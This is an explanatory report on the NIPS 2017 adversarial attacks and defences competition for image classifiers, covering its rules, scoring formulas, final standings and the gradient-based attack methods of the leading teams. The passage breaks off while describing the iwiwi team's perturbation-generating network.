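# The NIPS 2017 adversarial attacks and defences competition: final standings and the methods of the leading teams

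## The task, the rules and the basic methods

In the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, some programs altered photographs to make image classifiers mislabel them, and others were meant to label the altered photographs correctly. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran the competition from July to October 2017 for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, collected the entries and displayed the leaderboard.

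An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed its colour values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

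### Why a contest

Researchers test an ordinary classifier by setting some data aside and counting the errors the trained model makes on it. This test is unreliable against an adversary, because the attacker chooses the inputs and may choose ones that nobody expected. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, argued that a defence can do well against every attack its inventors prepared and still fail against the next one. New attacks are also hard to evaluate. If an attack beats a defence, the attack may be strong, or the researcher may have implemented the defence badly. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and the defences, and all of them want to win. The organisers considered the resulting evidence weaker than a mathematical proof but much stronger than a test of a defence by its own inventors.

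Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio organised the competition. It was one of five that the conference accepted out of 23 proposals, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), and it offered no prize money, only the chance to give a talk or present a poster at the results day on 8 December.

### The three tracks

Entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran. In the non-targeted attack track, a program received images and a number ε (epsilon), the most it could change any colour value of any pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. It had to alter the images so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them. A program in the targeted attack track also received a target class for each image and had to make the classifier choose that class. Programs in the defence track received altered images and returned one label for each, without access to the original images or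 ε.

An attack is white-box when the attacker knows the classifier and its weights, and black-box when the attacker does not. Some black-box attackers can send the classifier images and see its outputs, but those in this competition could not, so their attacks had to work on classifiers they had neither seen nor queried. The competition tested defences less severely than a determined adversary would, because nobody could study a rival's final defence and design an attack against it.

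### How a round ran

The organisers used the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so that teams could reuse existing classifiers. They collected new images so that nobody could tune a program to them. Kurakin and colleagues report that these images had never appeared in a public dataset, and that the organisers labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 of the images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

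*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) instead describes the test images as a deliberately "easy" subset of ImageNet itself, although Kurakin is also an author of the other account. Either way, the images were easy to classify. In the first development round, one of the organisers' classifiers labelled 97.9% of the unaltered test images correctly, against about 80% on the usual ImageNet test. Wrong labels in the contest were therefore usually due to an attack.

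At the start of each round, the organisers split the images into batches of 100 and randomly chose a perturbation limit ε of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch, so every attack had the same limit on the same images. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. If it ran over, the system stopped it and gave it the next batch.

The system then moved any colour value in a returned image that was more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, so attackers gained nothing by exceeding the limit. If a pixel's red value was 100, ε was 8 and the attack returned 120, the defences received 108.

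Finally, every defence labelled every attack's images, again in batches of 100 with 500 seconds per batch. Each batch held images from a single attack at a single ε, so a defence could try to infer properties of the attack from the whole batch. The entrant behind the code repository *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* used this approach to switch between two defences according to batch statistics.

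In the final round, the organisers ran all 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted attacks against all 107 defences, so each defence had up to 7,800 batches to label. A defence that used all its allowed time on every batch would have occupied a single machine for about 45 days. The organisers spread the work over 100 virtual machines and ran each program in a sealed software container, in case someone submitted malicious code.

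The organisers announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it on 4 July. Three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, used the public images. Final submissions were due on 1 October, and only the final round, which used the secret images, decided the ranking.

### Scoring

An attack earned a point each time it fooled one defence on one image, and a defence earned a point for each altered image it labelled correctly. The organisers divided the points by the number available, so that scores ran from 0 to 1. Write *A* for the set of attacks that counted, *D* for the set of defences that counted and *N* for the number of images. Of the *N* images that attack *a* altered, let *c*(*a*, *d*) be the number that defence *d* labelled correctly, *w*(*a*, *d*) the number it labelled wrongly and, for a targeted attack, *h*(*a*, *d*) the number to which it gave the target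 label. A non-targeted attack *a* then scored

$$\frac{1}{N\,|D|}\sum_{d\in D} w(a,d)$$

which is the share of images mislabelled, averaged over all counted defences. For a targeted attack only the chosen label earned a point:

$$\frac{1}{N\,|D|}\sum_{d\in D} h(a,d)$$

A defence *d* scored the share of images it labelled correctly, averaged over all counted attacks of both kinds:

$$\frac{1}{N\,|A|}\sum_{a\in A} c(a,d)$$

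After the contest the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which played no part in the ranking. For a defence it replaces the average over attacks with the single most damaging attack:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\min_{a\in A} c(a,d)$$

The worst-case score of a non-targeted attack is likewise the share of images it won against the defence that resisted it best.

The two measures can give different results, as in this toy contest with ten images, two non-targeted attacks and two defences. Each cell shows how many images the defence labelled correctly.

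| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Attack 2 | 4 | 7 |

Defence 1 ranks first with 14 of 20 possible points, an average score of 0.70, while Defence 2 has 13 points, or 0.65. But Defence 1 has a lower worst-case score than Defence 2, 0.4 compared with 0.6, because Attack 2 fools it on six of ten images. Attack 1 fools the defences four times in 20 (0.20) and has a worst-case score of 0. Attack 2 fools them nine times (0.45) and has a worst-case score of 0.3.

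An average score of this kind depends on who enters. Adding a dozen weak attacks to the toy contest would raise both defences' averages without making either defence safer. Targeted attacks had some of this effect in the real contest. When one caused a defence to output a wrong label other than the target, neither side got a point. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than non-targeted ones, but all of them counted in the defences' averages.

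A program that failed or ran out of time lost the points for the affected images, and the organisers stopped using it to score its opponents. Otherwise an attacker could have benefited from an image that made a defence crash, when the contest was meant to measure only classification. Dividing the published raw scores by the normalised ones gives 105 defences and 145 attacks used for scoring. If the submission totals include the organisers' own entries, the rule removed only two defences and 11 attacks.

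### Gradient attacks and transfer

Nearly every attack in the contest grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in the panda paper. A classifier's loss *J* is a number that rises as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down. FGSM computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

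$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y_{true})\right)$$

Changes this small can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by as much as ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs. A contest image was 299 pixels square with three colour channels, which makes 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

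One large step is crude, since the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. The basic iterative method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_0^{adv}=x,\qquad x_{N+1}^{adv}=Clip_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_N^{adv}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_N^{adv},y_{true})\right)\right\}$$

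Here *N* counts steps, and *Clip* is the same projection that the contest later applied to every image. A targeted attack subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class, so that each step makes the target more likely. The paper set the step α to one colour level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives five steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, the iterative methods confused the classifier more often than FGSM and with finer changes. The paper's later experiments kept ε to 16 or less, which was also the contest's limit, because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

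These methods need the gradient of the classifier under attack. Contestants did not have it, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one classifier to fool another. Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer with a one-step attack at an ε of about 16. Examples made against Inception v4, a Google classifier, caused an error rate of 60.2% on Inception v4 itself and 43.8% on the related Inception v3, which mislabels 22.0% of unaltered images. Transfer rates vary from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

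There is a trade-off between an attack's strength and how well it transfers to other models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an earlier study of ImageNet classifiers, found that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones and concluded that single-step attacks were best for black-box use. If that conclusion had held up, the iterative method would have been the wrong choice for this contest.

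An attacker can improve the chance of fooling an unseen classifier by attacking an ensemble, meaning several classifiers at once. An image that fools all of them is more likely to exploit something they share with the unseen one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) introduced the idea and reported better transfer for non-targeted attacks than with the other methods it examined. It was also the first work to find that a large share of targeted examples kept their target label on another model. However, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked three models together, they did no better against their own defended classifiers than when they attacked the three one at a time.

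### Adversarial training and the public models

The main tool the defenders shared was adversarial training, which trains a classifier partly on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his co-authors reduced the computation enough to make it practical by generating the examples with FGSM during training. On handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

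Tramèr and colleagues found a flaw in one-step adversarial training. The network being trained also supplies the gradients used to attack it, so training can succeed by making those gradients misleading instead of making the network robust. An adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% of examples computed from a separate model, Inception v4. When the researchers added a small random step before the gradient step, the error rate on examples computed from Inception v3's own gradient rose to 64.8%.

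Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. The gain was largest on Inception ResNet v2, a bigger Google classifier. Under the worst of 20 transferred attacks, its error rate was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with adversarial training and 27.0% with ensemble adversarial training. The method gave no such protection against white-box iterative attacks.

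Google put these models online for anyone to download. Kurakin's *Adversarially trained ImageNet models* lists five. The table adds their training sources and their ImageNet error rates from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Model | Source of adversarial examples in training | Errors, unaltered images | Errors, worst transferred attack | Date in file name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarial | Itself | 22.0% | 40.8% | 18 Aug 2017 |
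| Inception v3, ensemble of 3 | Itself, ordinary Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 23.6% | 34.0% | 18 Aug 2017 |
| Inception v3, ensemble of 4 | The same three and ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% | 18 Aug 2017 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble of 3 | Itself, ordinary Inception v3, ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% | 18 Aug 2017 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | Itself | 19.8% | 34.5% | 18 Dec 2017 |

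The last of the five files is dated after the contest ended, so entrants probably had the other four, along with ordinary Inception and ResNet classifiers from a public Google library.

The organisers also provided working sample programs, including an attack that only added random noise, FGSM, a one-step targeted attack and an undefended Inception classifier. Their strongest baselines in the final round were FGSM for non-targeted attacks, an iterative target-class attack (apparently with 20 steps) for targeted attacks, and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 for defence.

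That last model came first among 70 submissions in the first development round. Its makers then released it, probably about six weeks before the final deadline, judging by the file date. Many leading teams built their defences on it, but attackers could also download it and compute its exact gradients. So although the rules allowed only black-box attacks, an attacker could often work with the same network that a rival's defence used.

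## Final standings in the three tracks

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks, which had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. It won the defence and targeted attack tracks by about three percentage points each, and the non-targeted attack track by half a point.

Members of six leading teams helped to write the results paper by Kurakin and colleagues, which gives their names and affiliations.

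| Team | Members | Affiliation | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu, Xiaolin Hu | Tsinghua University | 1st in all three tracks |
| Sangxia | Sangxia Huang | Sony Mobile Communications, Lund | 2nd in both attack tracks |
| iyswim | Cihang Xie, Zhishuai Zhang, Alan Yuille, Jianyu Wang, Zhou Ren | Johns Hopkins University (first three), Baidu Research USA (Wang), Snap (Ren) | 2nd in defence |
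| FatFingers | Yao Zhao, Yuzhe Zhao, Junjiajia Long, Zhonglin Han | Microsoft (Yao Zhao), Yale University (Yuzhe Zhao, Long), Smule (Han) | 3rd in targeted attack |
| erko | Yerkebulan Berdibekov | Independent | 4th in defence |
| iwiwi | Takuya Akiba, Seiya Tokui, Motoki Abe | Preferred Networks | 4th in non-targeted attack |

Anil Thomas and Rafael Moraes competed under their own names. Tramèr and colleagues refer to defence teams by their Kaggle accounts, using liaofz for TSAIL, cihangxie for iyswim and rafaelmm for Moraes.

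In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k reports coming fifth in non-targeted attack, ninth in targeted attack and 23rd in defence. Sunny Raj, a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida (UCF), came 14th in defence, according to UCF's *Congratulations to Sumit Jha's PhD Student Sunny Raj* (2017). The university counts 108 teams in that track, one more than the results paper lists.

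### Defence

The table lists the top five, the organisers' best baseline and Moraes's entry, which had the highest worst-case score of any defence. The last column shows the median time for a batch of 100 images.

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.9532 | 0.1184 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.9235 | 0.2520 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.9148 | 0.2666 | 97 |
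| 4 | erko | 0.9120 | 0.2920 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.9106 | 0.0682 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.8717 | 0.5358 | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2) | 0.7729 | 0.0186 | 17 |

The organisers also published raw scores, which count the images each entry won. Dividing these by the average scores gives 725,000 available points in defence and 525,000 in each attack track. Each opponent accounted for 5,000 images, so the organisers probably counted 145 attacks and 105 defences. However, the iyswim team writes that its defence faced 156 attacks, the number submitted.

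TSAIL labelled 21,489 more images correctly than iyswim, or about 148 more out of every 5,000. The next four teams were much closer together, with only 1.3 points between second and fifth place.

None of the leading defences came close to the limit of 500 seconds per batch. TSAIL's was the fastest of the top five, as its paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), notes. The average times in that paper are within five seconds of the medians above, so a few slow batches can't explain the difference in speed.

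### Non-targeted attack

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.7816 | 0.1364 | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.7769 | 0.3412 | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 0.7740 | 0.2722 | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 0.7690 | 0.1352 | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 0.7556 | 0.3322 | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline (FGSM) | 0.3464 | 0.0174 | 17 |

TSAIL beat Sangxia by 2,514 images out of 525,000, or about 24 images per defence. Each defence accounted for 5,000 images, about twice the margin, so in principle one more or one fewer entry in the defence track could have changed the winner.

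Four of the top five attacks used most of the 500 seconds allowed. The limit probably lowered their scores. toshi-k chose 15 gradient steps to finish in time, and writes that more steps or more models would have made the attack stronger. The exception was iwiwi, whose program produced each altered image in a single pass through a trained network. Akiba, in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, recalls that other participants had noticed the short run time before the contest ended. He calls the program an order of magnitude faster than those of the other leading teams, though by the medians in the table it was about six times faster.

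### Targeted attack

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.4022 | 0 | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.3688 | 0 | 414 |
| 3 | FatFingers | 0.3680 | 0 | 493 |
| 4 | Anil Thomas | 0.3646 | 0 | 495 |
| 5 | WNP | 0.3479 | 0 | 487 |
| 24 | Baseline (iterative target-class attack) | 0.1998 | 0 | 127 |

TSAIL's lead here was 17,555 images. Sangxia took second place from FatFingers by only 391.

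The best targeted score is about half the best non-targeted score. Several leading teams found that an attack that makes one classifier output a chosen label rarely does the same to another. FatFingers built attacks on single models and tested them on others, using 1,000 images. The attacks made the other classifiers less accurate but almost never produced the target label. Huang also found that his targeted attack transferred poorly. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it concentrated on well-known public networks.

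The 40% may have come mostly from defences that used Tramèr and colleagues' released Inception ResNet v2 with little alteration. Tramèr and colleagues report that a majority of the final defences were built on this network. An attacker could compute a targeted attack on it and hope that the attack would also work on those defences. The same attack would have scored very little against a defence that used a different network or changed the image heavily first. This explanation is based on the teams' own experiments, since the results paper does not break the targeted scores down by defence.

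Kurakin and colleagues report that every targeted attack had a worst-case score of 0, meaning that for each attack, at least one defence never returned the target label on any of the 5,000 images. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would have returned it about five times. An accurate defence can return it less often because it usually returns the true label, and one such defence is enough to reduce an attack's worst-case score to zero.

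### Gains over the baselines

In the final round, the best entry beat the best baseline by 18.0 points in defence, 43.5 in non-targeted attack and 20.2 in targeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues compared these margins across the rounds and found that submissions kept improving on the baselines. But judging by the baselines' ranks, about half of the defences and non-targeted attacks and nearly two-thirds of the targeted attacks scored below the organisers' best baseline.

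In the defence track, much of TSAIL's margin over the baseline came from the baseline's decline. The baseline, an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, scored 95.3% in the first development round in August, ahead of the next defence at 89.9%. In the final it scored 77.3%, while TSAIL won with 95.3%. The scores are not strictly comparable because the two rounds used different images and attacks. But by the final, attackers had been able to download the baseline and had had two months to improve their methods, so TSAIL needed a better defence to match the baseline's August score.

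### Why the average and the worst case diverge

TSAIL's defence labelled 95.3% of all altered images correctly, but only 11.8% of those from its most damaging opponent. The average hides this failure because each attack had a weight of only 1/145. Without that opponent, the defence would have averaged

$$\frac{145\times 0.9532-0.1184}{144}\approx 0.959$$

The failure therefore lowered TSAIL's score by about 0.6 points, much less than its 3.0-point lead over iyswim. But this one attack caused 4,408 of the defence's 33,956 errors, or 13%.

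The attack with the best average was not the most damaging one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reprints the official results of TSAIL's non-targeted attack against several individual defences. The next table compares them with the error rates implied by the worst-case scores.

| Defence | Errors against TSAIL's attack | Errors against its most damaging attack |
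|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 13.6% | 88.2% |
| iyswim | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| Anil Thomas | 43.9% | 73.3% |
| Baseline (ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2) | 93.0% | 98.1% |

Against each of the top three defences, some other attack did much better than the winning attack, TSAIL's. TSAIL's attack came first partly because it almost always fooled defences like the baseline, whose network it had used to compute its changes to the images. Its lowest success rate in the table, 13.6%, matches its worst-case score of 0.1364. The defence that resisted it best was apparently TSAIL's own.

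Ranked by worst-case score, the top four defences fall in reverse order, with erko first, followed by Anil Thomas, iyswim and TSAIL. The final ranking was therefore a poor guide to the worst case. But four entries are too few to show that a high average makes a defence fragile, and fifth-placed Stanford & Suns had a lower worst-case score than any of them.

Moraes's entry ranked 24th, 8.1 points behind TSAIL on average, but no attack reduced its accuracy below 53.6%. It used the same network as the baseline and randomly altered each image before classification. The baseline, which lacked this step, had a worst-case score of 1.9%.

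Tramèr and colleagues observe that defences using their method, ensemble adversarial training, did better against the most damaging attack. The published scores support this only weakly. Their model on its own had the lowest worst-case score in the defence table, and TSAIL's defence also included two ensemble-trained networks. Goodfellow (2017) reported in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* that all top ten entries in the third development round used the method in some form. If the same was true in the final, the method can't explain the differences among the leaders.

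### A ranking weighted by opponents' strength

A participant with the Kaggle username anlthms proposed another way to score the contest, modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In PageRank, a link counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked page. Similarly, under this method an attack gets more credit for fooling a strong defence than a weak one. The resulting ranking put iwiwi first among the attacks. The participant was apparently Anil Thomas, since his defence is in a GitHub account with the same username.

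Akiba takes this as evidence that his team's attack was especially effective against the top defences, and suggests that this was because it differed in nature from the other attacks. However, iwiwi also had the lowest worst-case score of the top five attacks. At least one defence limited it to fooling 13.5% of the images, whereas Sangxia's attack fooled every counted defence on at least 34.1%.

The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose three defences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, according to their strength. Each cell shows how often an attack fools a defence.

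| | Strong defence (0.5) | Middling defence (0.3) | Weak defence (0.2) | Plain average | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 60% | 14% | 90% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 14% |
| Attack Q | 35% | 40% | 98% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 35% |

Attack P comes first in the weighted ranking because it does well against the strong defence, although the middling one nearly stops it. Attack Q wins on the other two measures because no defence comes as close to stopping it, and its success against the weak defence raises its plain average. Which attack is more dangerous depends on the target. An attacker who expects a strong defence of the usual kind might prefer P, while one who knows nothing about the defence and needs some success against any defence would choose Q.

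### The organisers' reading

Kurakin and colleagues also distinguished between the average and the worst case. The best defences were over 90% accurate on average across all attacks, which they took as a sign that high average accuracy against adversarial examples may be possible. But no defence scored above 53.6% in the worst case, so they thought that an adversary who found the right examples could still fool such a classifier. They saw the same gap in attacks, where the best average score was 78% and the best worst-case score was 34%. Overall, they were cautiously optimistic that practical systems could be reasonably robust when the attacker has only black-box access.

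The high averages do not depend mainly on the weak targeted attacks. If all 65 targeted attacks were counted, the other 80 of the 145 counted attacks were non-targeted. Even if all 33,956 of TSAIL's errors had been on these 80, its defence would still have labelled 91.5% of their images correctly. The worst-case scores are a stronger reason to doubt the defences. One attack fooled Moraes's defence, which had the best worst-case score, on 2,321 of 5,000 images, although the attackers had never seen or queried the finished defences.

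## How the leading attacks worked

The leading teams designed their attacks against several public networks, including Google's adversarially trained ones, and relied on the same image changes to fool other networks. The main difficulty was finding changes that transferred in this way.

### TSAIL: momentum

TSAIL started from the basic iterative method, which takes many small gradient steps, and added momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the change. Each step follows a running total of all the gradients so far, not just the latest one:

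$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here *g* is the running total, which starts at zero, and μ is the share of the old total that carries over. TSAIL set μ to 1, so earlier gradients kept their full weight. The size of the gradient varied from step to step, so the team divided each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. The attack took 10 steps of ε/10 each. At ε = 16, each step is 1.6 colour levels, and a value that moves in the same direction at every step ends at the limit.

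Suppose the gradient for one colour value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps. The plain method moves the value up, down, up and down, back to where it began. Momentum uses the running total of the gradients, which is 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the value goes up at every step, by 6.4 levels in total.

Dong and colleagues computed adversarial images using only Inception v3, at ε = 16, and tested them on Inception v4. FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of them and the plain iterative method on only 22.8%, which agrees with the earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer less well. Adding momentum to the iterative method raised its success rate to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to plain iteration getting stuck at a peak of the loss peculiar to one network, which momentum helps the attack escape. They also mention the simpler possibility that steadier directions make the total change to the image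 larger, as in the example above, and that a larger change may transfer better.

The submission attacked eight networks together by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Seven had equal weight: the three ensemble-trained networks and ordinary versions of Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a quarter of that weight. The ResNet had 101 layers according to Kurakin and colleagues and 152 according to Dong and colleagues.

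Dong and colleagues also attacked groups of networks and tested the resulting images on a network they had left out of the group. The images fooled the left-out network 70% to 88% of the time when it was an ordinary one, but only 23% to 40% when it was ensemble-trained. The contest entry depended less on this kind of transfer because it attacked all three ensemble-trained networks directly.

TSAIL's targeted attack used a different update, which divided the gradient by its standard deviation, added it to the running total and rounded the result to a whole number from −2 to 2. Some colour values therefore stayed the same while others changed by twice the usual amount. The program attacked two networks for 40 steps at ε = 4, and five networks for 20 steps at larger values of ε.

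### Sangxia Huang: random transformations

Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, also took repeated gradient-sign steps against several networks. For the non-targeted attack he computed the gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image. His program tried to solve

$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{E}_{\theta}\left[J\left(f_i(T_\theta(x^{adv})),\hat{y}\right)\right]$$

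where *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>k</sub> are the networks under attack. *T*<sub>θ</sub> is a projective transformation, the kind of distortion that appears when someone photographs a flat picture from a slightly different position. Its eight parameters, θ, allow it to rotate, stretch, shift or tilt the image. **E** stands for the average over small random values of θ. Computing that average exactly is hard, so the program drew a few values at each step and averaged their gradients. It also perturbed the image at random before taking the gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. An image that still fools a network after these distortions can't depend on the exact position of every pixel.

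The program did not receive the true labels, so Huang used a public classifier's prediction for the unaltered image as the label ŷ. This was a safe substitute because the contest's images were easy to classify.

Huang noticed that the attack usually fooled ordinary networks within three or four steps but took longer to fool adversarially trained ones. Once an ordinary network misclassified the image, computing more gradients for it had little benefit. He therefore set the step size and the list of networks for each step in advance, tuning them by trial and error on the development images.

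He tested the attack at ε = 16 on 18,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 labels correctly, using gradients from seven networks. Of the networks not used for gradients, Inception v4 mislabelled 91.7% of the altered images, and two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 mislabelled 62.8% and 58.1%. When Dong and colleagues left the same two networks out of TSAIL's attack, it made them mislabel 37.6% and 40.3% of images.

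The comparison is somewhat biased towards Huang, because Dong and colleagues used only images that every network in their tests labels correctly, while some of Huang's test networks would have mislabelled a few of his images without any attack. But this is unlikely to explain gaps of 25 and 18 points. The gaps are also consistent with the contest results, in which Huang's attack had the best worst-case score in the non-targeted track.

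### toshi_k: smoothed gradients

The fifth-placed non-targeted attack, by toshi-k, was much simpler. It ran the basic iterative method from CleverHans, a public library of attack programs, for 15 steps against the ordinary Inception v3, its adversarially trained version and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. The main addition was to smooth the gradient spatially, so that neighbouring pixels influenced each other's changes and the perturbation became blotchy instead of grainy. For example, if three neighbouring values have gradients of 5, −1 and 2, a simple average gives the middle one a gradient of 2, so it moves up with the others.

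Smoothing helped against defences that filtered their input, because filters remove fine grain more easily than broad patches. Berdibekov, whose defence used a median filter, writes in the results paper that during the contest attackers developed smoothed examples that fooled such defences up to 50% to 60% of the time.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) later gave a reason for smoothing the gradient. To make an adversarial image work after small shifts, an attacker can average the gradients from many shifted copies. If shifting the image only shifts its gradient, this average equals a blurred version of the original gradient. On that assumption, toshi_k's smoothing had a similar effect to Huang's transformations but needed only one gradient per network.

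### FatFingers: combining the networks

FatFingers, third in the targeted track, worked on how to combine several networks in one attack. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that network *i* gives to the target label, and *M* the number of networks. A probability ensemble averages the probabilities and then takes the loss, while a loss ensemble averages the networks' separate losses:

$$J_{prob}=-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\right)\ \le\ -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i=J_{loss}$$

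The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. An attack that lowers *J*<sub>loss</sub> therefore also lowers an upper bound on *J*<sub>prob</sub>.

The practical difference lies in the gradients. Write *J*<sub>i</sub> = −log *p*<sub>i</sub> for the loss of one network. Then

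$$\nabla J_{prob}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla J_i,\qquad \nabla J_{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M}\,\nabla J_i$$

Suppose two networks give the target label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The probability ensemble gives the second, more resistant network a weight of 0.01/0.91, or 0.011, and the first a weight of 0.989, so the attack is optimized almost entirely against a network that already outputs the target label. The loss ensemble gives each network a weight of 0.5. FatFingers found that the loss ensemble generally produced the target label more often for the same number of steps.

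Dong and colleagues found the opposite for non-targeted attacks. With momentum, averaging probabilities beat averaging losses by 1.4 to 4.9 points on each of the four networks they held out in turn, and averaging logits beat both. The same weights may explain the reversal, because in a non-targeted attack *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the true label, which the attacker wants to reduce. The probability ensemble therefore gives the most weight to the network that still assigns the true label the highest probability.

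FatFingers also found that the number of steps mattered more than any other setting, and that adversarially trained networks needed many more steps than ordinary ones. To save time, the team's method could drop a network from the sum once its loss was small enough. Huang's schedule saved time in a similar way, but he had to choose the networks for each step beforehand.

### Why targeted attacks transferred poorly

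Huang had to remove the random transformations from his targeted attack because they sharply reduced its success rate, even on the networks that supplied the gradients. With them, the altered images usually received a wrong label, but not the target label. Similarly, toshi-k's smoothing did no harm in the non-targeted attack but sometimes weakened the targeted one.

A non-targeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, which leaves room for extra requirements such as smoothness. A targeted attack needs one particular label, and two networks that classify a photograph the same way may still respond differently to a change meant to move it towards another class. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* had found that the target label rarely carried over from one network to another, even with larger changes. Dong and colleagues attacked six networks together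 at ε = 48, three times the contest's maximum. An ordinary network outside the group then gave the target label to 11% to 18% of images, but an ensemble-trained one gave it to fewer than 1%.

Later work suggests that the attacks also ran for too few steps. With five seconds per image, toshi_k ran 14 steps and TSAIL ran 20 or 40. *On Success and Simplicity* attributes the poor reputation of targeted transfer mainly to the habit of stopping after a few steps. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), one attack's success rate between two ordinary networks rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. In a harder case it rose only from 3.4% to 11.6%. The attacks in these tests all used momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, so these techniques can work in a targeted attack that runs for long enough.

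*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that targeted examples transferred much better when the attacker computed them on a network trained to resist very small adversarial changes.

### iwiwi: a network that produces the perturbation

Akiba, Tokui and Abe, the iwiwi team from Preferred Networks, did not search for a new perturbation for each photograph. They trained a neural network to produce one directly:

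$$x^{adv}=Clip_{[0,1]}\left(x+a(x;\theta_a)\right)$$

Here *a* is the attack network, θ<sub>a</sub> is its weights, and *Clip* keeps the colours within their valid range. The network is fully convolutional, meaning its layers apply small filters across the whole image. It outputs a change for every colour value.

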